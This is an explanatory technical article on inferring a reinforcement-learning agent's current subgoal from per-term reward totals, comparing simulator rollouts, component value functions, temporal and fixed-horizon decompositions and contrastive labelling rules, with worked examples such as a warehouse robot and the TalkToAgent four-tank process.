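A low discount factor limits how much later steps add to the total. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 22 steps carry 90 per cent of the weight, so extending the horizon $H$ beyond a few dozen steps changes little. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 230 steps to reach the same share, so the choice of $H$ matters much more.

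### Labels that flicker

With a fixed horizon of 10 steps and no running bonus, the label changes from approach to delivery when the robot is 10 m from the drop-off point, even though the robot's behavior doesn't change. The label changes because delivery now falls within the horizon.

Chance can make the label switch back and forth. Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 10 steps. Delivery then contributes 10 points on average, about the same as approach, with a standard error of about 2.2 over 20 rollouts. Either term is about equally likely to have the larger total, so someone who recalculates the label at every step may see it change several times in a row.

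One remedy is to keep the old label until another term has led by a set margin, such as two standard errors, for several steps. This also delays real changes. If the new term has to lead for three steps, the label for a four-step sidestep would appear when the manoeuvre was nearly over. Where a quick reaction matters, it may be better to show both leading terms and say that they are too close to separate.

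### When the simulated future is wrong

A small error in the simulator can cause a large error in a total. Suppose the simulated robot moves 1 m per step but the real one moves only 0.95 m. Over 16 steps, the real approach total is 11.4 instead of 12, a difference of 5 per cent. But the real robot doesn't arrive until step 17, so its delivery total is 0 instead of 20. Terms that reward a single event, such as a delivery, or penalize one, such as a collision, are especially sensitive to such errors.

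Errors also tend to build up over a rollout, which is a reason to keep the horizon short. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), which trains a robot policy partly on simulated experience, limits the length of simulated rollouts. For each horizon, it compares a discounted total from the simulator's predictions with the corresponding total from real observations, using the same actions for both.

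The same comparison works for individual reward terms. The actions from a recorded episode can be replayed in the simulator, and each term's simulated total compared with its real total at every horizon. If the gap between simulated and real totals is larger than the gap between the top two terms, the simulator isn't accurate enough to rank those two terms. Replaying fixed actions isolates the simulator's error, but it doesn't show how the policy might act differently once the simulated state has drifted.

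#### Information the agent does not have

An exact copy of the simulator can contain information the robot doesn't have. Suppose a second person, hidden from the robot's sensors by a shelf, is about to step out. A rollout from the true state ends in a collision and a total of −50. That is a useful warning, but the robot can't be acting on it.

To explain the agent's behaviour, it's better to sample the hidden parts of the state from what the agent could have inferred. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) runs its simulations from beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible hidden state. If the robot can infer a 10 per cent chance that someone is behind the shelf, and would collide with anyone there, the collision contribution is −5. Most neural policies don't store such probabilities in a readable form, so whoever writes the explanation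 has to estimate them separately.

#### Other people and vehicles

A rollout also needs a prediction of what everyone else will do. CEMA estimates the probability of each goal and route for every other vehicle, then draws one combination for each simulation. Some options have a predicted probability close to zero and would almost never come up, so Gyevnar and colleagues adjust each probability $\theta_i$ to

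$$\frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the number of options and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in most of their tests. With two options at 100 and 0 per cent, the adjusted figures are 92 and 8 per cent.

This adjustment helps uncover possible causes, but it biases the totals. Suppose the person in the warehouse is predicted to stand still with certainty, and the only alternative leads to a collision. The adjustment then changes the collision contribution from 0 to about −4.2. Increasing $\alpha$ had little effect on CEMA's ranking of causes, but contributions should use the best available probabilities, unadjusted.

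A more direct way to find out how others affect the agent is to change them and rerun the simulation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model can remove a vehicle, add one or change what it does. Each run returns the vehicles' actions and the named reward components. In one scene, a car changed lanes after another vehicle moved into its path. When the other vehicle was removed, the car stayed in its lane. The warehouse equivalent would be to remove the person and see whether the robot drives straight on. If it does, the person caused the sidestep, which the five totals don't show.

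Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, including three with hidden vehicles and two in which another driver behaved irrationally. A separate language model read the explanations and tried to pick the car's goal from four options. Its accuracy improved for four of the five models, for example from 50 to 73 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. But the standard errors were about 10 percentage points, and the evaluator scored 56 per cent with no explanation. The AXIS figures also use the best-rated explanation from up to ten rounds. The results suggest that simulated alternatives help to identify goals, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

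### TalkToAgent and the four tanks

In the four-tank process that Kim and colleagues used to test TalkToAgent, water drains from the two upper tanks into the two lower ones. The agent controls the voltages of two pumps, and the target levels for the lower tanks change from time to time. Because the tanks are connected, correcting one level can disturb the other.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\left[100(\hat{x}_{1,t}-\hat{s}_{1,t})^2 + 100(\hat{x}_{2,t}-\hat{s}_{2,t})^2 + \lVert\hat{u}_t-\hat{u}_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

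where $\hat{x}_{1,t}$ and $\hat{x}_{2,t}$ are the levels of the two lower tanks, $\hat{s}_{1,t}$ and $\hat{s}_{2,t}$ are their targets, and $\hat{u}_t$ contains the two pump voltages, all on normalised scales.

GPT-4.1 plays five roles in the system. A coordinator chooses the analysis that fits the user's question, a coder writes any new code, an evaluator checks it, a debugger repairs it, and an explainer describes the resulting charts. The coder splits the reward using the original Python function and a description of the tanks, but has no instruction to check that the parts add up to the original reward. The risk of an incorrect split is small for this formula because its three terms are easy to see, but larger for rewards that multiply or clip their terms.

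Kim and colleagues write the agent's expected return as a sum over terms and an unlimited number of steps. Each step lasts 20 seconds and the discount factor is 0.9, so the rewards after the first 44 steps, or about 15 minutes, together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight.

When asked what the agent was trying to achieve "in the long run" at 4,000 seconds, the system answered that the agent was mainly correcting the second tank, accepted larger pump changes to do so, and would then return to balancing all three objectives. The system cited the second tank's large negative reward and how quickly that tank's error shrank.

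#### What the experiments measured

Kim and colleagues measured how well the coordinator matched 90 questions to the right type of analysis. They tested four versions of GPT, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and repeated the test ten times. Accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano without examples to 97.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 with examples. Most errors involved questions that more than one type of analysis could have answered.

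They also measured failures in code generation. The coder had up to ten attempts to write each of ten alternative control policies, such as one that switches the pumps between two settings, and the researchers repeated the test seven times. Adding the debugger reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error. The tests didn't cover the code that splits the reward, so the failure rate for that code is unknown.

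Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only qualitatively, judging them accurate and intuitive after comparing them with the charts. They didn't score them against a known subgoal. The four-tank process is a well-known test problem, and the explainer also receives a description of it, so a plausible explanation could come partly from general knowledge of such tanks. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, addresses this concern in explanations of why reinforcement-learning agents fail.

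### Is the largest shortfall the aim?

A large penalty shows that something is wrong, but not that the agent is trying to fix it. In the tank process, the environment draws new target levels every 40 steps. The user asked about step 200, a multiple of 40, so the targets probably changed at that step. Just after a change, the size of a penalty mostly reflects how far the target has moved.

Consider two hypothetical controllers that start with an error of 0.1 in the first tank and 0.3 in the second. Controller A reduces the second tank's error to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 over the next four steps, while the first tank's error stays at 0.1. Controller B halves the first tank's error, then eliminates it, and leaves the second tank's error at 0.3. Without discounting, the totals over five steps are as follows.

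| Controller | What it corrects | First tank's total | Second tank's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second tank | −5 | −14 |
| B | First tank | −1.25 | −45 |

If we take the term with the largest negative total as the subgoal, we conclude that both controllers are correcting the second tank, and the evidence looks stronger for B, which ignores that tank. If we take the term with the highest total instead, we pick the first tank for both controllers, which is right for B but wrong for A.

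The change in each penalty over the rollout is more informative. The second tank's penalty falls from 9 to 0 under A and stays at 9 under B, while the first tank's penalty falls only under B. TalkToAgent's answer included this kind of evidence, namely how quickly the second tank's error shrank, which supports its conclusion better than the size of the penalty does.

A shrinking penalty doesn't prove that the agent is working to reduce it either, because water draining from an upper tank can correct the level in a lower one whatever the pumps do. One of Kim and colleagues' other analyses estimated how much each input influenced the agent's actions at 4,020 seconds. The second tank's error had the most influence on the first pump, and the first tank's error on the second pump. This suggests that the agent was working on both tanks at once and that a single subgoal label would leave out part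 of what it was doing.

The other analysis reversed the agent's pump actions between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. In the original run, the first tank's level initially moved away from its target. Reversing the actions prevented this but caused a larger movement away from the target in the second tank, and overall control got worse. The agent apparently allowed a temporary error in the first tank to avoid a worse one in the second. The totals from its own policy could not have shown this trade-off.

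## Estimate the totals without a simulator

A rollout needs a simulator that can start from the agent's present state. If no such simulator exists, or if it is too slow to run at every step, the totals have to come from experience. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already learn a value function, which estimates the total reward that the agent can expect from each state if it goes on following its policy. A component value function does the same for a single reward term:

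$$V_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_k(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

This is the formula for a contribution with the horizon removed. The component values add up to the agent's overall value, just as the contributions add up to the expected reward over the horizon. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) proves a version of this for agents with several goals, where the values of the separate goals add up to the value of the whole set. Each goal's value counts rewards only until the agent reaches that goal or the episode ends.

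### From component values to short-horizon totals

To see how component values relate to rollouts, cut the infinite sum after $H$ steps. The first part is the contribution $C_k(s)$. The rest is what the agent can expect from the term once it has reached the state $s_H$, discounted by $H$ steps:

$$V_k(s) = C_k(s) + \gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_k(s_H)\right]$$

Rearranging gives the contribution:

$$C_k(s) = V_k(s) - \gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_k(s_H)\right]$$

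The value $V_k(s_H)$ is zero if the episode ends before step $H$. The figures below are for the warehouse robot, with $\gamma = 1$ and episodes of 100 steps, where the robot stands still after its delivery.

| Reward term | Component value now | Component value 10 steps later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running bonus | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Approach | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Energy | −3.2 | −1.2 | −2 |
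| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The last column matches the totals from the 10-step rollout. If we leave out the constant running bonus, delivery has the largest component value, but approach has the largest 10-step contribution. Delivery is worth 20 points both now and ten steps later, so it cancels out when we subtract one value from the other. A label based on component values is therefore often closer to the agent's overall task than to its current subgoal.

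Discounting narrows the gap only if $\gamma$ is fairly low. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 74 per cent of the total discount weight falls after the first 30 steps.

The difference formula is useful for labelling recorded episodes, because the log records which state the agent reached $H$ steps later. Adding up the logged rewards also gives a total, but a noisier one. For the robot with a 2 per cent chance of a collision, the logged total is either 0 or −50. An accurate component value function gives a contribution of −1 in every episode, as long as the danger has passed by the end of the horizon.

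The formula subtracts two large numbers to get a small one, so small errors in the learned values can cause a large error in the result. Suppose a term adds 1 point per step forever and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its component value is 100 and its 10-step contribution is 9.6. If the learned value is 5 per cent too high now and 5 per cent too low ten steps later, the formula gives 19.1, about twice the correct contribution.

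### Learn every term under the same policy

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action: the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues split this into one estimate per reward term. Their algorithm, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action that is best for all the terms together:

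$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

It then updates every term using that one action, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate:

$$Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^+)\right]$$

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, uses the same update except that it replaces $Q_k(s',a^+)$ with $\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$, the value of the action that is best for term $k$ alone. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to speed up learning. A single term often depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier for a network to learn than the overall value.

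No single policy can achieve all of the resulting values. For the warehouse robot, the best policy for energy alone is to stand still, so the energy estimate for a step forward would be −0.2 instead of −3.2. The delivery estimate would still be 20, although a robot that stands still never delivers anything. The approach and delivery totals would also stay the same if the robot drove through the person, because only the collision term reflects the harm.

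Juozapaitis and colleagues showed how this can ruin an agent's behaviour in Cliffworld, a small grid game where a gold bar is worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15 ends the game. In the cell just below the treasure, the agent with the hybrid architecture kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. It could still take the treasure on the step after a bump, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the treasure estimate for moving right was about 14.85. The gold estimate was also positive, because the agent could go back for the gold instead. Any gold estimate above 0.15 made the total for moving right larger than the 15 points for moving up, and the agent faced the same choice after every bump.

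Cliffworld is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare the learned component values with the correct ones for each agent's policy. Decomposed reward Q-learning ended with almost no error, while the hybrid architecture's error stayed large. They also tested a variant that updates each component value with an action drawn from the exploring policy, which sometimes acts at random. The variant's values therefore include the results of random moves that the finished agent no longer makes, but in Cliffworld its error was also close to zero.

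The researchers proved that each term's estimate converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof covers only agents that store a separate number for each state and action. With neural networks, the estimates can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the hybrid architecture produced large positive values for terms that can only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. This suggests quickly checking any set of component values for positive values on terms whose reward is never positive, since those terms should never have them.

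The shared-action rule also works in actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to a two-legged robot, updating every term's value with the next action from the robot's actual policy. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their actor-critic agent performed about as well with component values as without them. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward term its own branch of the value network and trains with PPO, a widely used algorithm. It still calls the design a hybrid reward architecture, so the name isn't enough to tell whether the values describe the actual agent. That can be checked in the line of code that picks the next action in the update.

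### Recover the timing

Component values show how much reward each term will contribute but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With $\gamma = 0.95$, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The values are close, but the drone collects the coins one at a time and reaches the treasure only at the end.

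#### Predict the next N rewards

Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single value for each action with $N+1$ numbers. The first $N$ are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the expected sum of all later discounted rewards. For the drone, flying down gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and flying up gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26.

The network learns by shifting its own predictions along by one place. A reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next action. If $q_i$ is the prediction for $i$ steps ahead and $a'$ is the best action in the next state, the targets are

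$$q_0 \rightarrow r, \qquad q_i \rightarrow \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a'), \qquad q_N \rightarrow \gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\right]$$

where the middle target applies from $i=1$ to $N-1$. Each number needs its own target. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the sum, it did not learn the correct sequence. To look further ahead without a larger network, one output can also cover several steps at once, at the price of less exact timing.

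The method can start from an existing agent. Towers and colleagues took trained agents for three Atari games and used each as a teacher for a new network, which learned first from 1 million steps of the teacher's experience and then from 4 million steps of its own. This took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and training ran about 10 per cent slower than for an ordinary agent. With $N = 25$, the new agents slightly outscored their teachers:

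| Game | Teacher's score | New agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from a single training seed. They also show that the new agents are not exact copies, so an explanation based on the new network describes the new agent and may be wrong about the old one.

In a Space Invaders example, the network predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. The predictions for 6 and 15 steps ahead were sharp, while the later ones spread over several steps. Towers and colleagues checked the sum of the predictions against the teacher's values, but the sum can be right even if the predicted timing is wrong. They don't report comparing the individual predictions with the rewards that later arrived.

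Temporal Reward Decomposition splits the total by time rather than by reward term. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two splits in future work. A subgoal label would need one sequence per term, so the warehouse robot, with five terms and a horizon of 10 steps, would need 55 outputs for each action. The running sums of each sequence would then give that term's contribution at every horizon up to 10, without simulation.

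#### Learn a value for each horizon

Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, leaves the agent alone and trains a separate explainer. It uses fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning, which estimates a value for each horizon from 1 to $H$. For reward term $k$ and horizon $h$, the update moves the estimate towards

$$r_k + \gamma\, Q_{k,h-1}(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

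with $Q_{k,0} = 0$. What the agent can expect over ten steps is the next reward plus what it can expect over the nine steps after that. The estimate for $h = H$, averaged over the policy's first action, is the contribution $C_k(s)$ itself, so there is no need to subtract one large value from another. Subtracting neighbouring horizons gives the expected reward at a single step.

The training data can come from a different policy, as long as that policy tries every action in every state. Ruggeri and colleagues proved that the estimates then converge to the correct values for agents that store a separate number for each state and action.

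In a test of the method, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off without running out of fuel. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of failing, as if the taxi were stuck in traffic. The explainers predicted the probability of events such as a pickup, a drop-off or refuelling at each of the next 30 steps. Multiplying each probability by the reward for the event gives the expected reward from that event at that step.

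With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger only from step 18 onwards. Predicting events alongside rewards can reveal a subgoal like refuelling, which a label based on reward totals would miss because refuelling earns no reward of its own.

Training the policy took 500,000 steps, while each of the six explainers took 5 million. The environment was small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probabilities, which they compared with the predictions in the states the policy visited over 10,000 episodes. For the actions the policy chose, the root-mean-square error was about 0.02 or less for every event, but the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 depending on the event. Errors reached 0.78 for actions the policy did not choose.

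An occasional large error can change a subgoal label. The largest error in the probability of running out of fuel was 0.17. Running out carries a 100-point penalty, so the expected penalty at that step would be off by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20-point reward for dropping off the passenger. The errors were mostly underestimates, because all estimates started at zero and an estimate that is too low at one horizon lowers the estimate at the next.

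Ruggeri and colleagues preferred direct estimates to rollouts in a learned model of the environment, because errors build up over a rollout. Their method has not yet been tested outside the small taxi world, and they list continuous problems, such as tuning a radio network, as future work.

### What a finished value function cannot reveal

Most existing agents learned a single value function and no component values. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that the outcome an agent expects cannot in general be recovered from such a function after training. In their example, two actions from a starting state lead to different second states. In each second state, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. An optimal agent gets 2 points either way, so both starting actions have a value of 2, and we can't tell from that value which second state the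 agent is heading for. The same problem arises in any task with more than one optimal policy.

Two states can have the same overall value but different correct subgoal labels, and the component values distinguish them. Suppose both states are worth 2 points, from a delivery in one and from recharging in the other. The delivery and recharging values are then 2 and 0 in the first state, and 0 and 2 in the second.

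This result doesn't apply when a simulator is available, because the proof concerns what can be worked out from the values alone. A rollout also uses the policy, including any tie-breaking rule, and shows which state the agent enters. Without a simulator, one can still run the finished policy in its real environment and fit component values to the rewards that follow. *CrystalBox* (2023) takes a similar approach for controllers that depend on unpredictable outside inputs. It collects runs of a fixed policy on recorded inputs, then trains a separate network to predict the return from each reward term. The policy doesn't change, so the explanation is about the original agent.

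However, a simulated rollout shows what the policy will bring about, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it learned to overestimate the risk of going over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating new hands would show the true risk but not the overestimate that explains why the agent stopped early.

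To capture such expectations, Yau and colleagues learn a belief map during training. For each state and action, the map holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to take each action in each state. Each time the algorithm updates a value, it updates the map in the same way. If the values and the map both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the reward for each visit and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's learned value. Using only one term of the reward gives that term's component value, so a single map is enough for any split of the reward, including one chosen after training.

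The map's drawback is its size. A task with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 5,000 state-action pairs, and the map needs 5,000 entries for each pair, or 25 million in total. Yau and colleagues also extended the method to neural networks, but this loses the guarantee of an exact match with the agent's values. They tested the method on blackjack, pole balancing and a taxi game, and describe it as best suited to small problems.

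The distinction matters if the warehouse robot trained among careless people and now works among careful ones. Rollouts in today's warehouse would put the collision contribution near zero. Component values saved from training could still show a large expected collision penalty, and they would better explain why the robot keeps its distance.

### Component values in air combat

*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses learned component values much like subgoal labels. The agent flies one of two aircraft in a two-dimensional simulation and chooses among nine combinations of turning and changing speed. Its reward has three terms: pointing at the opponent (weight 0.4), being behind it (0.4), and keeping a suitable distance (0.2). The agent learned a separate value network for each term while training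 against an opponent that moved at random.

The researchers first displayed the three values for the current state, but in a fast-moving fight the values jumped between similar states and were hard to follow. They then grouped states into four tactical situations (offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on) and split each by which side the opponent was on. For each group, they calculated each term's average share of the total and called the term with the largest share dominant. With the aircraft 2,000 m apart and the opponent on one side, pointing at the opponent was dominant in every situation except neutral, where being behind it was. One might expect a human pilot in a defensive position to care more about getting behind the opponent.

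The most useful finding was that the shares differed between mirrored situations, even though left and right make no difference to the physics. In two simulated fights with mirrored starting positions, the agent closed in on its opponent in one but not in the other. In the fight where it hung back, the distance term favoured speeding up, but the term for being behind the opponent outweighed it, so the agent slowed down. Component values worked well for locating this fault in the policy.

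The values for each reward term were less good at explaining single decisions. In one example, they were almost the same for all nine actions, including one that would have put the agent's aircraft in front of its opponent. When values cover a long future, one small movement changes them very little, so the dominant term may be the same whatever the agent does. Saldiran and colleagues did not test whether the dominant term matched what the agent was working towards. They studied one agent in a simplified simulation. Their averages describe typical behaviour in a situation and can hide what the agent is doing at a given moment.

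### Component values for whole grasps

Lu and colleagues' robot arm chooses whole grasps instead of small movements. Its input is an image of the table from above, and each pixel represents a grasp at that point. A separate network for each reward term gives every pixel a value, and the robot picks the pixel whose values have the highest sum. The networks all use the same next action in their updates, so their values describe the policy the robot actually follows.

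In the grasping task, the robot had to pick up cubes, leave bowls alone and prefer some colours to others. One reward term gave 1 point for a cube and nothing for a bowl, and the other gave between 0 and 1 for the colour. Over ten runs, the robot made the best choice about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. In a second task, a drone looked for a landing spot that was flat and not grey. Each run involved only one choice, and both methods scored 90 per cent. Splitting the reward did not noticeably harm performance, but the tests were too small to show that it helped.

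The simplest explanation that Lu and colleagues offer names the term with the highest value for the chosen action. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube over a red one, with these values:

| Object | Colour value | Shape value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Colour is the largest term for the chosen cube, but only by 0.041. Both objects are cubes and earn the same shape reward, yet their shape values differ by 0.229. Some of that difference may reflect how likely each grasp was to succeed, but if even a fifth of it is learning error, the error exceeds the 0.041 gap that decides the label. Comparing the two cubes term by term is clearer, because the blue cube's colour value is 0.54 higher and its shape value is lower. Lu and colleagues offer this comparison as a second kind of explanation, using the reward difference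 method of Juozapaitis and colleagues.

### Rollouts or learned values

More rollouts reduce random error but can't correct a faulty simulator, while a learned value function returns the same estimate every time you query it, even if that estimate is wrong.

| | Rollouts | Component values | Fixed-horizon values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The policy and a simulator that can restore the present state | Experience with every reward term logged, during or after training | The policy and logged experience that covers the actions of interest |
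| Cost | $n \times H$ simulator steps per label | Training once, then almost nothing per label | Training once, with an estimate for every horizon and term |
| Bias | Errors in the simulator | Learning errors, and rewards from long after the subgoal | Learning errors, which carry over from short horizons to long ones |
| Variance | High for rare events, lower with more rollouts | None between queries, but retraining can change the answer | None between queries, but retraining can change the answer |

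The best method often depends on how many labels are needed. Twenty rollouts of 10 steps take 200 simulator steps per state. One of Ruggeri and colleagues' explainers needed 5 million steps, which would be enough for rollouts in 25,000 states. A developer who wants to examine a few hundred moments is better off with rollouts if the simulator is accurate. Fixed-horizon values work better for a robot that has to display its subgoal continuously, because they match the definition of a contribution and take almost no time to look up. Component values are worth saving whenever someone trains a new agent, since they require little extra computation and record expectations that rollouts can't recover later.

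Learned values also need checking against real totals. In logged episodes held out from training, the average predicted contribution of each reward term should match the average total the agent went on to collect from that term. It is best to check each kind of state separately, because an explainer that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in the few states where a rare penalty decides the label.

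## Choose the term that counts as the subgoal

Rollouts and learned values both give one number for each reward term. Turning these numbers into a subgoal label requires a rule, and different rules can give different labels for the same numbers. The table applies five rules to the warehouse robot's next 10 steps, in which it sidesteps for 4 steps and then advances 6 m.

| Rule | Running bonus | Approach | Energy | Collision | Delivery | Label |
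|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest signed total | 10 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Running bonus |
| Largest absolute total | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Running bonus |
| Largest share of the absolute totals | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Running bonus |
| Largest departure from the usual level | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Approach |
| Largest contrast with going straight on | 0 | +2 | −1.2 | +50 | 0 | Collision |

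The usual levels are invented for the example. On earlier trips from the same spot, the robot averaged 10 points for the running bonus, 9.5 for approach, −2 for energy and 0 for delivery. It hit somebody on 1 trip in 100, so it averaged −0.5 for collisions.

### Rules that use only the agent's own totals

Choosing the term with the largest signed total suits rewards made mostly of gains. A penalty can never total more than zero, so this rule picks a penalty only if no other term has a positive total. Choosing the largest absolute total can select a penalty even when other terms have positive totals, but only if the agent incurs that penalty. If the robot drove into the person, its collision total would be −50 and the label would become "collision" when the robot had failed to avoid one.

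Shares show how strongly a term dominates, and Saldiran and colleagues averaged them over many states. In a single state, dividing by the sum of the absolute totals leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing by the ordinary sum is riskier, because a negative sum reverses the ranking. For example, a tank controller with totals of −5 and −14 gets shares of 26 and 74 per cent, so choosing the largest share picks the larger loss.

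Comparing each total with its usual level cancels constant terms. The robot's approach total is 3.5 points below normal, so a developer can tell that something is holding it up. But the robot is giving up approach reward, not pursuing it. If only increases count, the label becomes "collision", with a lead of 0.5. That label seems to fit, but the robot would get the same +0.5 in an empty aisle because it would hit nobody there either.

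### Penalties that the agent avoids

A penalty totals zero both when the agent avoids it and when it was never a threat, so we can't tell the two cases apart by ranking the agent's totals. We also need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

If the robot had gone straight on, it would have hit the person at step 4 and stopped there, but stayed powered. Its totals over 10 steps would have been 10 for the running bonus, 4 for approach, −0.8 for energy, −50 for collision and 0 for delivery. The last row of the table shows the robot's actual totals minus these. Going around the person earns 50.8 more points than going straight on, and 50 of those points come from the collision term. A positive difference on a penalty means the agent avoided some of that penalty, so the label should read "avoiding the person".

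This label is also steadier than labels based on raw totals. Over the first 3 steps, sidestepping only loses the robot 3 points of approach reward. At every horizon from 4 to 100 steps, the collision term has the largest difference.

The result depends on how the reward treats a collision. If a collision also ended the episode, the lost running bonus would exceed the 50-point penalty at horizons of 55 steps or more, and the label would change to "running bonus". Scale still matters because multiplying the approach term by 26 would raise its difference from 2 to 52.

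### Which alternative to compare with

The label also depends on which alternative the robot's behaviour is compared with. The next table compares it with five alternatives over 10 steps. The differences for the running bonus and delivery are zero in every row.

| Alternative | Approach | Energy | Collision | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | +2 | −1.2 | +50 | Collision |
| Pass on the other side, which takes 6 steps | +2 | 0 | 0 | Approach |
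| Stand still | +6 | −2 | 0 | Approach |
| Move at random | +6 | 0 | +1.6 | Approach |
| Step forward once, then follow the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The random robot moves 1 m forward, back, left or right with equal probability. On average it gains no distance, and it hits the person in about 3 per cent of runs, which lowers its score by 1.6 points.

All of these labels are correct, because each compares the robot's behaviour with a different alternative. Compared with standing still, the behaviour gains distance, which explains why the robot moves at all. Compared with going straight on, it avoids a collision, which explains why the robot moves sideways. A label should therefore include the alternative, as in "avoiding the person, compared with going straight on".

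The last row shows why changing a single action is often not enough. After one step forward, the robot is still 3 m from the person, so its policy sidesteps as before and every total stays the same. The robot collides with the person only if the simulation keeps it moving forward for 4 steps. Kim and colleagues allow for this by holding an alternative action over an interval. In one test, they fixed a pump's voltage for 200 seconds, or 10 steps, before returning control to the agent.

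The method of van der Waa and colleagues could miss the collision for a similar reason. The bonus they give to the user's chosen action fades with distance. If it fades on a scale of 2 m, about 10 per cent of it remains after 3 m, so the simulated robot may step aside at the last moment. They also offer two ways to list the differences between policies. One lists only what happens under the agent's own policy, which would leave out an avoided collision because the collision happens only under the alternative. The other would include it, since it lists what is unique to either policy.

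#### Ways to choose it

Published methods choose the alternative in several ways:

- *MACIE* (2025), which measures how much each agent contributes to a group's results, suggests a random policy, taking no action, or an earlier and weaker version of the policy.
- Yau and colleagues subtract the expected outcomes of the second-best action from those of the best.
- *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a policy by how it differs from one that is already known.
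- Kim and colleagues also accept a style of behaviour, such as "conservative". At each step, their conservative controller moves the pump settings only part of the way towards the agent's choice, 30 per cent in one example.

A random policy is easy to define, but it does so many things badly that we learn little about the present moment from the comparison. The second-best action can be too similar to the chosen one. For the robot, it may be passing the person on the other side, and the comparison would then show a saving of 2 steps and no difference in danger.

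Avoidance is better explained by comparing the agent's actions with what it would have done if the obstacle weren't there. Running the policy in the simulator without the person gives those alternative actions, which are then replayed with the person back in place. In the replay, the robot drives straight into the person, which produces the 50-point difference. If removing an object doesn't change the agent's actions, the agent isn't responding to that object, and the next one can be tested. Each test takes only one or two extra simulations if nothing is random.

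If no removal makes a difference, standing still is a sensible fallback. Once the robot is past the person, this correctly gives "approach". Some systems, such as the four-tank process, have no object to remove. In that process, the nearest equivalent of standing still is to leave the pumps at their current settings.

### When one term is enough

The standard form of contrast in this literature is the reward difference explanation, which Juozapaitis and colleagues defined using learned component values. For an action $a_1$ that the agent prefers to $a_2$ in state $s$, the difference for term $k$ is

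$$\Delta_k = Q_k(s,a_1) - Q_k(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for choosing $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason against it. The differences add up to the agent's overall preference. Rollouts can produce the same kind of list by subtracting each term's total under the alternative from its total under the policy.

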